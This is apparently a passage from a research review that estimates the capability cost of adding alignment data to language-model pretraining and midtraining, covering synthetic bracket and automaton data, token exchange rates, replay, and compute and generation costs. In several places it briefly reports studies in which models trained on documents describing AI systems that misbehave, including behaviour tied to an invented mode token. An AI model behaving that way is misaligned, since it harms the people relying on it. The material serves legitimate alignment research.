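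In an early draft, the team reported that fine-tuning on harmless tasks returned the baseline model to the misalignment rate it had before post-training, while the models trained with alignment data stayed aligned. They withdrew the claim after repeating the test with much more fine-tuning data and a slightly different mixture, because the baseline no longer reverted.

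## Experiments that tested the same data both ways

The cleanest side-by-side tests of adding and replacing tokens used synthetic data that isn't alignment data. They show how much the choice of comparison can change a result, but they don't measure the alignment tax.

The main experiment of this kind is the study mentioned earlier, in which Stern and colleagues trained models on artificial sequences before natural language. Researchers hope that this first phase, called pre-pretraining, teaches general skills, such as keeping track of what came earlier, so that the model needs less text to learn language. Several groups had already reported gains from pre-pretraining.

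### Brackets and cellular automata

The bracket sequences contain only brackets, of 128 types. Every open bracket must eventually close, but brackets of different types can cross, as in ( [ ) ]. To predict which brackets may close next, a model must remember which ones are still open.

A cellular automaton is a grid of coloured cells that changes in steps. The same rule sets every cell's next colour, based on the colours around it. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) used small neural networks with random parameters as the rules, with a new rule for every training sequence. Each sequence lists the successive states of a 12 by 12 grid with ten colours. To predict the next state, the model has to work out the rule from the earlier states.

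### Extra compute and shared compute

For the added-token comparison, Stern and colleagues trained models with 336 million parameters on 50 million, 100 million or 1 billion tokens of web text, with or without training them on synthetic data first. They tuned the training settings separately for each case and tried several amounts of synthetic data. The table gives the amounts that led to the lowest loss.

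| Web text (tokens) | Best amount of brackets | Best amount of automata | Loss compared with the best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 20 million | 500 million | Lower with either |
| 100 million | 1 billion | 500 million | Lower with either |
| 1 billion | 5 million | 100 million | No clear difference |

Most of the models that gained had trained for much longer than their baselines. With 100 million tokens of web text, the best bracket model trained on eleven times as many tokens in total as its baseline. A baseline with that much extra compute could have trained on its web text again, so the gain doesn't show that brackets were a good use of it.

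Stern and colleagues therefore also fixed the total compute and spent 0%, 1%, 5% or 10% of it on the synthetic phase. In one version, the models had only 100 million tokens of web text and a budget of 10¹⁸ operations. That was enough for a model with 561 million parameters to process about 300 million tokens, so the baseline went over its text about three times. Spending 1%, 5% or 10% of the compute on synthetic data made the loss worse than spending none. With 100 million tokens of web text, the synthetic sequences helped when they came with extra compute but hurt when they replaced some of the repeated training on that text, although the models in the fixed-compute version were also larger.

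The team tried the 10% share only when text was scarce. When text was plentiful, they tested shares of 1% and 5% at three compute budgets and searched for the best model size each time. The table gives the loss on web text in bits per byte, a unit that doesn't depend on how a model splits text into tokens.

| How the compute was spent | 1 × 10¹⁸ operations | 3 × 10¹⁸ operations | 9 × 10¹⁸ operations |
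|---|---|---|---|
| Web text only | 0.9794 | 0.9234 | 0.8733 |
| 1% on brackets | 0.9802 | 0.9248 | 0.8765 |
| 5% on brackets | 0.9828 | 0.9270 | 0.8763 |
| 1% on automata | 0.9803 | 0.9239 | 0.8751 |
| 5% on automata | 0.9830 | 0.9272 | 0.8765 |
| 5% on a different web corpus | 0.9804 | 0.9238 | 0.8735 |

The top row allows an estimate of how much displacing the usual data raises the loss. Nine times as much compute lowered the baseline's loss from 0.9794 to 0.8733. On that trend, discarding 5% of the compute would raise the loss by about 0.0025. Using that 5% for brackets or automata raised it by 0.0030 to 0.0038. Displacement therefore accounts for around 70% of the increase, and the rest suggests that the sequences themselves did slight harm.

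The longest runs trained 881-million-parameter models on 50 billion tokens, 1% of them in the synthetic phase. Neither brackets nor automata improved the loss or the benchmark scores. This is good evidence against a large benefit, but the same trend predicts that displacing ordinary data would raise the loss by only about 0.05%, which would have been hard to detect in these runs.

### Exceptions on benchmarks

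Every result is the average of three runs with different seeds. When text was plentiful, the standard deviation of the loss was usually between 0.0001 and 0.0007 bits per byte, small enough for even a 1% replacement to show up in some cases. Benchmarks were much noisier, and on a few of them the synthetic data appeared to help:

- Adding brackets to 50 million tokens of web text raised the average over a suite of 22 benchmarks from 2.4 to 3.2 out of 100.
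- At the smallest budget with plentiful text, the baseline scored 8.8 on the same suite. Spending 1% of the compute on code gave 10.4. Spending 1% or 5% on artificial documents that define made-up names and later refer back to them gave 9.7 and 10.8.
- With scarce text, spending 10% on those artificial documents raised accuracy on BLiMP, a grammar test, from 72.1% to 73.1%.

The gains at the smallest budget with plentiful text are doubtful, because using 1% of the compute on a different web corpus raised the score to 10.6. Swapping 1% of web text for other web text should change almost nothing, so the three baseline runs probably scored a little low by chance. The team also made dozens of such comparisons, and some would have looked favourable by chance. On individual tests within the two suites, synthetic data raised some scores and lowered others, with no clear pattern.

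### A better baseline removes a gain

Stern and colleagues also reproduced one of the earlier successes, in which Lee and colleagues reported that training a 400-million-parameter model on automata first improved its perplexity by 8.6%. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. In the reproduction, a model trained on 164 million automaton tokens and then about 9 billion tokens of web text had 5.4% lower perplexity than one trained on the web text alone.

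The team then changed the random starting values of the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens. The original setup drew these values with a standard deviation of 1. Reducing it to 0.02 improved the baseline by 9.0%, more than the automata had, and left no gap between the two models. The team didn't search again for the best amount of automaton data under the new setting, so the data might still provide some gain.

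In the experiments with 336-million-parameter models, the synthetic data still seemed to help at 1 billion tokens of web text under two other ways of setting the initial parameters. The gain disappeared only with the initialization that gave the lowest loss overall. The same problem could affect alignment research. If the added alignment data makes up for a badly tuned training setup, an added-token comparison will understate the tax for a developer with a better setup.

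Lee and colleagues have evidence that the gains don't come only from the starting values. Training on automata worked better than copying only simple statistics of trained parameters into a new model. They also saw gains in models with 3 billion parameters trained on 98 billion tokens. But neither result shows that their baseline was as good as it could have been.

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* also reports gains in larger models. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on about 1 billion tokens of brackets and then 63 billion ordinary tokens averaged 62.3% on ten benchmarks, while the baseline averaged 62.0% after 84 billion ordinary tokens. In shorter runs, a control whose first phase was equally long but used ordinary text did about as well as the baseline, so the extra training alone doesn't explain the gain. However, most configurations were run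 only once, and the team didn't vary the initial parameters or claim any improvement in loss.

In another task, models first learned to remove repeated items from a list, and their later benchmark average was 7.2 points below the baseline's. This phase made up about 5% of training and replaced no ordinary text, so the drop was a large addition tax.

### How many ordinary tokens one synthetic token replaces

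An exchange rate can express both comparisons in a single number. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, introduced one for bracket sequences, which they call the marginal rate of substitution:

exchange rate = ordinary tokens saved / synthetic tokens used

In their example, one model reaches some loss after 10,000 steps on web text. Another reaches the same loss after 500 steps on brackets and 6,000 on web text. The 500 steps on brackets replaced 4,000 on web text, so the exchange rate is 8, and the whole run is 35% shorter.

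The exchange rate is the value τ from the scaling-law calculations, measured instead of assumed. Replacing ordinary tokens with the data therefore helps only if the rate is above 1, while adding the data helps if it is above 0.

Hu and colleagues measured the exchange rate for models with 160 million parameters trained on about 665 million tokens of web text. The table gives the final loss and the exchange rate for several kinds of data in the first phase.

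| Data in the first phase | Final loss on web text (nats) | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.780 | – |
| Brackets that can cross | 3.741 | 7.15 |
| Brackets that must nest | 3.743 | 3.57 |
| Held-out web text | 3.754 | 6.65 |
| Sequences repeated once | 3.792 | −0.25 |
| Random binary strings | 3.810 | −6.60 |

In a larger test, which used a 1-billion-parameter model and 1.63 billion tokens, the crossing brackets had an exchange rate of 17.3, meaning that about 33 million bracket tokens had the same effect as about 570 million tokens of web text.

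A control matters here because each token of held-out web text appeared to be worth 6.65 tokens of web text, when it should have been worth one. Hu and colleagues point out that their control is not the same as simply training for longer, because the learning rate warms up once in each phase. This two-phase schedule probably also accounts for much of the apparent value of the brackets. Against the control, the advantage of brackets shrinks from 7.15 to about 1.1 tokens of web text per token. The difference in final loss, 0.013 nats, was also slightly smaller than the variation between runs.

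The training schedule can also hurt a control. Stern and colleagues found that resetting the optimiser, the part of the training software that keeps running averages of past updates, raised the loss of their web-text control. They therefore trained it in one continuous run and recommend that others do the same. Otherwise, the synthetic data may seem better than ordinary text only because the control's training was interrupted unnecessarily.

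An exchange rate also applies only to the amount of data tested. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, 33 million tokens of crossing brackets worked best, and using more made the later loss worse again. The first tokens can therefore have a high rate and the next ones a negative rate, so applying a rate from a small experiment to much more data could give a badly wrong answer.

### A worked example for alignment data

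None of the alignment-data experiments described so far trained separate models for the two comparisons. Three kinds of run would be enough to measure the exchange rate and both taxes. For example, a team could train 1-billion-parameter models on 10 billion ordinary tokens, on 10.5 billion ordinary tokens, and on 10 billion ordinary tokens plus 0.5 billion alignment tokens. Each run should have its own full learning-rate schedule, and the team should test all the models on the same held-out ordinary text.

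The refitted Chinchilla law predicts losses of about 2.633 and 2.625 nats for the two ordinary models. If the model with alignment data has a loss of 2.631 (an invented figure), then:

1. The alignment data lowered the loss by 0.002 nats, so the addition tax is −0.002.
2. The same number of ordinary tokens lowered it by 0.008, so the length-matched tax is 0.006.
3. The exchange rate is 0.002 / 0.008 = 0.25, and the 0.5 billion alignment tokens were worth 125 million ordinary ones.

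Seed noise in Stern and colleagues' runs was typically about 0.0003 bits per byte, or roughly 0.001 nats per token. With that much noise, single runs would give the exchange rate to within about 0.2, and three runs of each kind to within about 0.1. But at 500 billion ordinary tokens plus 1% alignment data, the extra ordinary tokens would lower the loss by only 0.0004 nats. Single runs would then give the exchange rate only to within about 3, which is too imprecise to tell whether the alignment data was better than ordinary text or harmful. A team would do better to measure the rate in small models with a larger share of alignment data, then check whether it changes as the models grow.

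Exchange rates calculated from benchmark scores can be extreme. Tice and colleagues describe the effect of their alignment data on general capabilities as marginal. But if doubling the training text adds five points, as assumed earlier, their largest drop would mean an exchange rate of about −47, with each alignment token cancelling the benefit of 47 ordinary ones. Because scores rise so slowly with more text, a few points of noise can translate into a huge number of tokens. The bracket model's apparent saving of 21 billion tokens could also be noise, since its lead at that point was only 0.3 points.

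The exchange rates for brackets and automata are weak evidence about the rate for alignment data. Stern and colleagues found that models began to lose their skill at the synthetic sequences as soon as natural-language training started. Mixing the sequences into every batch prevented this, but didn't always significantly improve the loss on web text. Alignment data is mostly ordinary prose, and the models in the pretraining studies usually see it alongside other text, so they are likely to lose less of what they learn from it.

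### Synthetic text that beats repeated text

Synthetic data can also give better results when the total number of training tokens is fixed. In *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a limited collection of web documents to train a model to write a new document related to a given one. Given a forum post about coffeehouses in San Diego, for example, it wrote an essay mostly about espresso machines. The team then trained new 3-billion-parameter models on a mixture of real and synthetic documents.

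The baseline repeated the real documents 20 times. A third model trained on the same number of tokens but had access to far more real text. The table gives average accuracy on six question-answering benchmarks.

| Training tokens | Unique real tokens | Synthetic tokens | Baseline | With synthetic text | With far more real text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 billion | 10 billion | 75 billion | 47.7% | 50.0% | 53.2% |
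| 1 trillion | 50 billion | 125 billion | 55.4% | 56.2% | 57.1% |

The replacement tax is negative in both rows. The synthetic text improved every benchmark, but its average gain was less than half the gain from more real text. The synthetic documents were therefore better than further repeats of old text, but the mixture was still worse than fresh real text.

In the smaller experiment, the 75 billion synthetic tokens replaced roughly the last seven of the baseline's 20 passes over the real documents. Yang and colleagues found that the model trained with synthetic data started out behind the baseline and overtook it only once the baseline had stopped improving. In Stern and colleagues' scarce-text experiment, the synthetic data took compute from a run with only about three passes, when repeating the text still helped. The two groups also used different kinds of synthetic data, since Yang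 and colleagues' documents are natural language about the same subjects as the real ones.

The amount of synthetic data also mattered. In the smaller experiment, most of the question-answering scores peaked at about 75 billion synthetic tokens and were lower at 100 billion. In the larger one, 125 billion worked better than 250 billion on every measure but one. The comparison covers only the tokens in the final run, so it leaves out the compute used to generate the documents and to pretrain the model that wrote them.

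A fixed-budget comparison for alignment data should use the baseline the developer would really train. A developer who would otherwise repeat the same documents 20 times loses much less capability by replacing some of those tokens with alignment data than one who still has fresh text.

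## Alignment data in midtraining and continued training

The largest model given alignment data throughout pretraining in these experiments has 6.9 billion parameters. Researchers can use much larger models if they add the data late, because they can start from a base model that someone else trained. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) did this with models of up to 550 billion parameters. But the number of alignment tokens is a poorer guide to how much capability a model loses when they are added late in training than when they are added early.

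### Why a late token counts differently

Late stages are short, so the same amount of alignment data is a larger share of them than of pretraining. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an experiment with about 340 million tokens of documents. In a model trained like Olmo 3, that would be 0.006% of pretraining but 0.34% of midtraining. OpenAI trained on the documents in a separate stage with nothing else mixed in.

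The learning rate is also falling. At a lower rate, the model learns less from each token, but later steps overwrite less of what it has learned. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, measured the net effect by testing finished models on their own training data, in training order. A low loss on a batch means the model has retained it well.

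They then trained 610-million-parameter models on 50 billion tokens each, placing 5 billion tokens of a code-rich mixture in a different tenth of the run each time. The models learned code best when the mixture appeared where retention was highest. If the learning rate fell steadily to zero, this point was late in training, slightly before the end. If the rate instead dropped abruptly to 1% of its peak after 70% of the steps, the best place was before the drop.

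Part of the explanation is a formula for how much each training step contributes to the final parameters. AdamW, the usual training algorithm, shrinks the parameters slightly at every step, so earlier updates gradually fade. The weight of the update at step i is

c_i = η_i × λ × (1 − η_(i+1) × λ) × (1 − η_(i+2) × λ) × …

where η is the learning rate at each step and λ is the strength of the shrinking. Suppose the learning rate falls in a straight line to zero, and updates at its peak fade over about a tenth of the run. The weight is then highest 68% of the way through training. It is half as high at 90%, and a twentieth as high at 99%. Early updates also lose some of their effect because the rest of the model changes around them. Bergsma and colleagues therefore add a factor that grows during training, which moves the best position later.

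A separate stage can also cause forgetting. In pretraining, the alignment documents appear among perhaps a hundred times as much ordinary text, which continues to train the model's other skills. A separate stage includes only the ordinary text that developers choose to mix in, so the model may lose capability even though the alignment documents displaced nothing. The addition tax can therefore be positive.

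### What each baseline isolates

The simplest baseline is the model without the added stage. Comparing it with the treated model measures the stage's total effect, including forgetting, the effect of extra training steps and any harm from raising the learning rate again. A developer deciding whether to add the stage needs to know this total, but it doesn't show what caused any loss of capability.

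A length-matched control goes through an equally long stage of ordinary text instead. Baines and colleagues mixed their documents about the trading charter with an equal amount of text from Dolmino, a corpus used to develop Olmo 3, and trained their control on Dolmino alone. As in pretraining, this comparison measures what the developer gives up by not using more ordinary text. It also cancels out any harm that both stages do, for example by raising the learning rate.

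A baseline model can also train on synthetic documents with a neutral or opposite message. Baines and colleagues also included a baseline of this kind, trained on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. Neutral documents control for the general effects of synthetic text. Opposite documents also keep the subject the same, so they isolate the effect of the message. But if the alignment documents and the baseline documents damage the model equally, the comparison will not show that damage.

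Suppose a model scores 60.0 without an extra training stage, 60.3 after a stage of ordinary text, 59.5 after one of neutral documents and 59.4 after one of alignment documents. The alignment tax is then 0.6 points measured against no extra stage, 0.9 against ordinary text and 0.1 against neutral documents.

### What the midtraining experiments measured

OpenAI started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models. It trained one copy on documents from Tice and colleagues in which AI systems behave well, and another on the versions in which they misbehave. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through the same post-training on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training. They did not differ significantly in their scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, or on CodeForces programming problems.

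This design used no replay, so any forgetting had a good chance of showing up. But the researchers tested the models only after long training on similar skills, which could have repaired any damage. GPQA Diamond also has only 198 questions. At 75% accuracy, the difference between two models would have a standard error of about four points if their errors were independent, so a two-point loss could easily go unnoticed.

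The benefit was also small. The three models had similar average scores on tests of alignment in agentic tasks, where a model acts through tools. On most of the chat tests, the model trained on good AI behaviour and the one trained on bad AI behaviour scored about the same, and at least as well as the model that skipped the stage. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have helped by making alignment more salient, whether the AI in them behaved well or badly.

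O'Brien and colleagues instead used documents describing AI systems that misbehave only in a special mode, marked by an invented token. They hoped that a model later fine-tuned on dangerous advice in that mode would still behave well outside it. The main model, with 120 billion parameters, trained on 300 million tokens of these documents and 300 million of replay. It gave risky advice in 21% of test cases, compared with 49% for a baseline that had the same later training but skipped this stage.

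All the models scored within what the team calls a narrow band on most of eight capability benchmarks, which included tests of mathematics, science and factual recall. The team ran them to check that the differences in misalignment didn't come from badly damaged models, and the scores do rule out a collapse in capability. They are less useful for estimating a small loss, because the error bars show variation between five versions of the later fine-tuning, not between repeated midtraining runs. The peak learning rate in midtraining was also only a fifth of that in the fine-tuning, which probably limited forgetting.

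One comparison kept the data and token counts the same and changed only which tokens counted toward the loss. The main model had the invented token in its context but was never trained to predict it. A version that was trained to predict the token was more misaligned and slightly less capable.

The team also trained models on documents about harmless modes. In one mode the AI relates every question to baking, in another it brings up the Golden Gate Bridge, and in a third the mode changes nothing. These models were less misaligned than the baseline that skipped midtraining, but usually more misaligned than the models trained on documents about unsafe modes. Comparing only with that baseline would therefore have overstated the effect of what the unsafe-mode documents said.

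At a much smaller scale, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,500 to 5,400 documents promoting compassion for animals, or roughly 3 to 5 million tokens. As a neutral baseline, they trained a model on documents about urban density made in the same way. The compassion model scored 55.7% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 44.8% for the urban-density model.

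Scores did not change significantly on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a short passage. This is weak evidence about mathematics or coding. The training used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed, so forgetting may be worse when developers train the whole model.

Kutasov and colleagues' experiments at Anthropic measured alignment but included no capability benchmarks, so they provide no estimate of the capability cost. They first compared training on 14 million tokens of stories with a baseline that skipped the stories but had the same chat fine-tuning. Later, they added about 30 million tokens of stories to a larger set of documents about Claude's constitution, and this cut misaligned behaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

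Model spec midtraining, another method from Anthropic researchers, teaches a base model the rules its developer wants it to follow and the reasons for them. In one set of tests, a 41-million-token stage let a 32-billion-parameter model reach a given level of alignment with about a fortieth of the fine-tuning data needed by a baseline that skipped the stage. In a smaller experiment, two models trained on documents that gave different reasons for the same preferences about cheese. After identical fine-tuning, one preferred affordable options in unrelated areas such as art and transport, and the other took more pro-American positions on political questions. This comparison isolates the effect of the documents' content, but the method's main results also concern behaviour, not capability.

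| Study | Alignment tokens | Replay share | Baselines | Capability result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 340 million | None | No such stage; misaligned documents | No significant difference on two benchmarks |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 300 million | 50% | No such stage; documents about harmless modes | Similar scores on most of eight benchmarks |
| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | 3–5 million | None described | Documents about urban density | No significant change on HellaSwag |
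| Kutasov and colleagues | 14 million or more | Not given | No such stage | Not measured |

None of the four used an equally long stage of ordinary text as a baseline. Their results suggest that a short alignment stage doesn't have to do obvious damage, but they don't show how much a model could have gained from using the same steps for more code or mathematics.

### How replay trades against alignment data

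Replay makes a late stage partly an addition and partly a fixed-budget trade. If a developer has *a* alignment tokens and wants replay to make up a share r of the stage, the stage must contain

total tokens = a / (1 − r)

A training stage with 300 million alignment tokens takes 600 million tokens in total at 50% replay and about 333 million at 10% replay. If the developer limits the stage to 600 million tokens, lowering replay from 50% to 10% raises the number of alignment tokens from 300 million to 540 million. The whole stage is still an addition to pretraining, but when its length is fixed, each extra replay token replaces an alignment token.

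Spiegelhalter, Franke and Hutter (2025), in *Balancing Synthetic Data and Replay for Enhancing Task-Specific Capabilities*, tested this trade-off with data unrelated to alignment. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to solve simple reasoning puzzles, such as working out which room someone is in after several moves. They used five token budgets from 10 million to 1 billion, each with 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% replay from educational web text. They also trained models on the web text alone as a reference.

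Replay of 5% to 10% was enough to preserve general knowledge. More replay left a smaller share of the data for puzzles and brought no meaningful benefit. Puzzle scores stopped improving at about 316 million tokens, and at 1 billion both puzzle scores and general knowledge were slightly lower. A longer stage can therefore use more compute and produce a worse model.

However, scores on GSM8K, a school mathematics test that the team left out of the main average, fell despite the replay. Adding a little mathematics to the replay largely fixed the problem, so the abilities that replay protects depend on its content as well as its share of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues drew all their replay from a formal-logic collection of about 128 million tokens, repeating each document about 2.3 times, which may have helped reasoning more than factual knowledge. The 50% share could be larger than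 necessary, but we can't tell from the puzzle results, because alignment documents are more like ordinary prose than puzzles are and may cause less forgetting.

Replay need not make training longer. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (Kotha and Liang, 2026) kept the total number of steps fixed by shortening the first stage whenever replay was added to the second. This moved ordinary text later in training without reducing its amount. In models with 150 million parameters, the right amount of replay also improved performance on the new material, by as much as increasing the amount of that material up to 1.87 times would have. Replay no longer helped with code when three quarters of the code had already appeared in the first stage. Including alignment data in pretraining might similarly reduce the need for replay later.

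Replay also affects the comparison with a model that skips the stage. The treated model in the inoculation study was trained on the alignment documents and on 300 million more tokens of logic text than the baseline. If the logic text improved reasoning, it could have hidden some harm caused by the documents. A control trained only on replay would help separate the two effects.

### Whether late steps are too valuable for alignment data

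One argument against placing alignment documents late in training is that they displace the text that would have helped the model most. Models often improve quickly near the end of training. In the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), benchmark scores rose gradually until the learning rate began to fall after about 10 trillion tokens, and then rose sharply, especially in school mathematics and multi-step reasoning. Developers also save some of their best data for this period. In the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), the best of four training recipes increased the share of curated data over the final 10% of training, as the learning rate fell.

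Part of the late improvement comes from the learning-rate schedule, not from the content of the late tokens. The Index SLM team compared three schedules, and all three ended with nearly the same loss. The schedule with a long constant phase had a higher loss for most of the run, then caught up quickly once the rate fell. On three side branches of an 8-billion-parameter model's training run, the LLM-jp-4 team lowered the learning rate early, and scores rose rapidly on each. Replacing 1% of the late tokens should preserve most of this improvement.

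If late training has diminishing returns, that also limits how much capability a model loses when alignment data replaces other tokens. Suppose 50 billion tokens of midtraining raise a model's average score by five points. Removing 1% of them evenly should then lower the score by at most 1% of that gain, or 0.05 points. The loss could be much larger if alignment data took up half of the stage.

Adding alignment data late may also require far fewer alignment tokens. Tice and colleagues found that their models usually reached their final misalignment rates relatively early in midtraining. They tested the models every 8.4 billion tokens, so if 1% of those were synthetic, each interval contained about 84 million synthetic tokens. When prompted to behave well, their continued-training model did as well as the model trained with alignment data throughout, although it saw a tenth as many synthetic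 tokens.

The disagreement therefore depends on two ratios. A late ordinary token may be worth v early ones, and late insertion may need only 1/k as many alignment tokens for the same effect. Late insertion has the lower displacement cost if v is less than k. In the example above, each billion tokens of midtraining adds 0.1 points on average. If doubling the text from 250 to 500 billion tokens adds five points, as assumed in earlier sections, the last billion tokens of pretraining add about 0.014 points. In that case v is about 7 and k is roughly 10, so late insertion has the lower displacement cost.

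On those assumptions, the loss from replacing 0.5 billion late tokens would be about 0.05 points, slightly less than the 0.07 estimated earlier for 5 billion early ones. Both are far smaller than the roughly two-point losses in the two models that Tice and colleagues gave alignment data only late in training, so harm from the documents, forgetting or noise would matter much more than the replaced tokens.

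Timing within the late period also matters, because at the very end, when the learning rate is close to zero, the model learns little from an alignment token and would have learned little from the token it replaced. Bergsma and colleagues think such poor timing could explain why training on GSM8K's training questions at the end of pretraining did not improve the largest Llama 3 model's score on that test.

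Adding alignment data in a separate stage, after the learning rate has already decayed, avoids displacing ordinary text late in pretraining but may be less efficient. Kotha and Liang found that new data placed in the final learning-rate decay of a single run was as effective as 2.8 to 9.9 times as much data in a separate fine-tuning stage. A developer who adds a stage to a finished model may therefore need several times more alignment data than one who replaces tokens before the model is finished.

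Using fewer alignment tokens is an advantage only if the benefit lasts. The model trained on animal-compassion documents initially scored 76.8%, compared with 40.4% for the model trained on question-and-answer pairs about animals, but after ordinary fine-tuning on 5,000 examples they scored 52.2% and 51.7%. Adding more alignment data may not help either. When O'Brien and colleagues varied the amount from 10 million to 1.8 billion tokens, misalignment was lowest at 300 million and higher at 1.8 billion. OpenAI chose midtraining because it is easier to test safely than a change to pretraining, but suggests that the effects of earlier data might better survive reinforcement learning. If so, a developer might accept a greater loss of capability from displacing other pretraining data to get a more durable result.

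## Costs counted in compute, money and scarce text

If alignment data lowers a model's benchmark score by two points, or raises its loss by 0.01 nats, a developer can convert that gap into the compute needed to recover the lost capability, and then into money. The change in score or loss alone doesn't show how much recovery would take.

### From a gap in scores to a multiple of compute

The method starts by training a series of untreated models with increasing amounts of compute and plotting their loss against compute. The resulting curve shows how much compute an untreated model needs to reach the treated model's loss. The slowdown is the compute the treated model used divided by that amount.

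Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, applied this to models from which they had tried to remove medical knowledge, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A classifier labelled each token as medical or not. In one version, they left the medical tokens in the input but did not train the models to predict them. In another, they also replaced those tokens in the input with a placeholder. They compared both versions with filtering out whole documents.

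For the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, hiding the medical tokens caused a more than 7,000-fold slowdown on medical text, meaning that an unfiltered model would have needed less than 1/7,000 of the compute to predict medical papers equally well. Document filtering caused a slowdown of about 30-fold.

The figure of 7,000 is probably rough. If all the models trained on the same number of tokens per parameter, the largest used only about 890 times as much compute as the smallest, which had 61 million parameters. The matching unfiltered model would then be smaller than any of these, so the estimate must extrapolate below the smallest model. The loss of medical ability was certainly large, though, since the filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

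That slowdown was the purpose of the filtering, so it doesn't count as an alignment tax. The unintended effect was far smaller. Token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology questions and had no visible effect on other science subjects or on the humanities and social sciences. Rathi and Radford report these effects as benchmark accuracy, not as multiples of compute. An overall MMLU score would have mixed the intended and unintended effects, because they counted six of its subjects as medical.

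The unintended displacement cost depends on how precise the filter is. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only half of the tokens in them were medical, so removing those documents discards about as much non-medical text as medical text.

The same method works for alignment data. If each alignment token is worth τ ordinary tokens, a model of fixed size trained on w ordinary tokens and a alignment tokens has

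slowdown = (w + a) / (w + τa)

In the previous example, 10 billion ordinary tokens plus 0.5 billion alignment tokens were as good as 10.125 billion ordinary ones. The slowdown is 10.5 / 10.125, or 1.037, so the developer used 3.7% more compute than an untreated model would have needed.

Replacing tokens and adding them give nearly the same slowdown. If alignment tokens teach nothing general (τ = 0), replacing 5 billion of 500 billion tokens gives a slowdown of 500/495, and adding 5 billion gives 505/500, both about 1.01. The slowdown counts the treated model's extra tokens, which an added-token comparison of benchmark scores does not.

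In a long training run, each further token lowers the loss very little, so a small gap in loss can mean a large amount of compute. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, with model size fixed, a loss increase of 0.01 nats corresponds to a slowdown factor of 1.03 at 1 billion tokens and 1.27 at 500 billion.

Benchmark noise grows in the same way. If doubling the training text adds five points, as assumed earlier, Tice and colleagues' largest drop of 4.6 points corresponds to a slowdown factor of about 1.9. The 1.3-point spread among their models' averages is enough to produce a factor of 1.2.

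### The price of 1% more training

Each of Tice and colleagues' models took about 20,000 H100 hours, which cost about $35,000 at $1.75 an hour. Training on 1% more tokens adds about 200 hours, or $350.

The extra training costs little compared with even a small loss of capability. On the same assumption about doubling, if a treated model had lost a tenth of a point, an untreated one could match it for about $480 less. If the whole 4.6-point drop were real, an untreated model could match the treated one for about $18,500, so the lost capability would be worth about $16,500 of compute. A developer deciding whether to add or replace tokens at this scale should therefore worry much more about how the alignment data affects the model than about the cost of the longer run.

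### The price of writing the documents

Fixed-budget and added-token comparisons both start with finished documents, so neither includes the cost of generating those documents, which can be far more than $350.

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, compared the generation costs of four synthetic datasets, including their own, FinePhrase. Minder and colleagues give the cost of the reflections they inserted into web documents. The last column of the table uses each rate to calculate the cost of 5 billion tokens at $1.75 per GPU-hour. Tice and colleagues used that amount of synthetic text in pretraining.

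| Dataset | Generator | Tokens generated | GPU-hours | Cost of 5 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinePhrase | SmolLM2, 1.7 billion parameters | 486 billion | 14,700 | $260 |
| SYNTH | A fine-tuned model | 80 billion | 4,000 | $440 |
| Cosmopedia | Mixtral 8x7B | 25 billion | Over 10,000 | Over $3,500 |
| REWIRE | Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 400 billion | 352,000 | $7,700 |
| Reflections | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 2.7 billion | 13,000 | $41,000 |

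At the FinePhrase rate, generating a token takes slightly less compute than training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on it once. At the REWIRE rate, it takes about 24 times as much compute as that training. A developer who generates the text with a commercial model pays by the token. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, 5 billion tokens cost $5,000, and at $10 per million they cost more than the training run.

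The reflections took so much computing time because the generator had to read long instructions and much of a document to write each short reflection. Pretraining the 3-billion-parameter model took about 9 × 10²¹ operations by the standard estimate. At the efficiency of Tice and colleagues' runs, that is about 7,900 GPU-hours, so writing the reflections probably took more computing time than pretraining a model on them. Three models of that size shared the same reflections, which spreads the computing time across them.

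Niklaus and colleagues found that generators larger than about 1 billion parameters brought little or no further benefit for most ways of rephrasing web text. Most of the researchers work at Hugging Face, which also made SmolLM2, the generator that did best. They judged the text by its effect on general benchmarks, not by whether it taught good values, so a small, cheap generator may still not be good enough for alignment data.

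The choice of generator did matter for reflections. Minder and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss-120b could annotate 102 million documents in 10,800 GPU-hours, about half as many as the Qwen model needed. An AI judge accepted 90.6% of gpt-oss-120b's reflections and 95.4% of Qwen's, and the gap was wider on the more harmful documents.

The compute and labor used before the final documents exist are also costs, which Leike's terminology classes as development tax. Minder and colleagues used 2,631 GPU-hours on a pilot with 10 million documents, then repeated it several times with different kinds of reflections. Six of them also reviewed samples by hand to calibrate the judge.

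*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) gives an unusually complete account of the compute used for synthetic text unrelated to alignment. Its system, SynPro, rewrites a small collection of web documents in new forms. SynPro trains its generator by reinforcement learning, rewarding text that is well written, faithful to the source and useful to the model in training. The table gives H100 hours for the whole process.

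| Model trained | Training the generator | Generating text | Pretraining | Share spent on synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million parameters | 26 | 33 | 162 | 27% |
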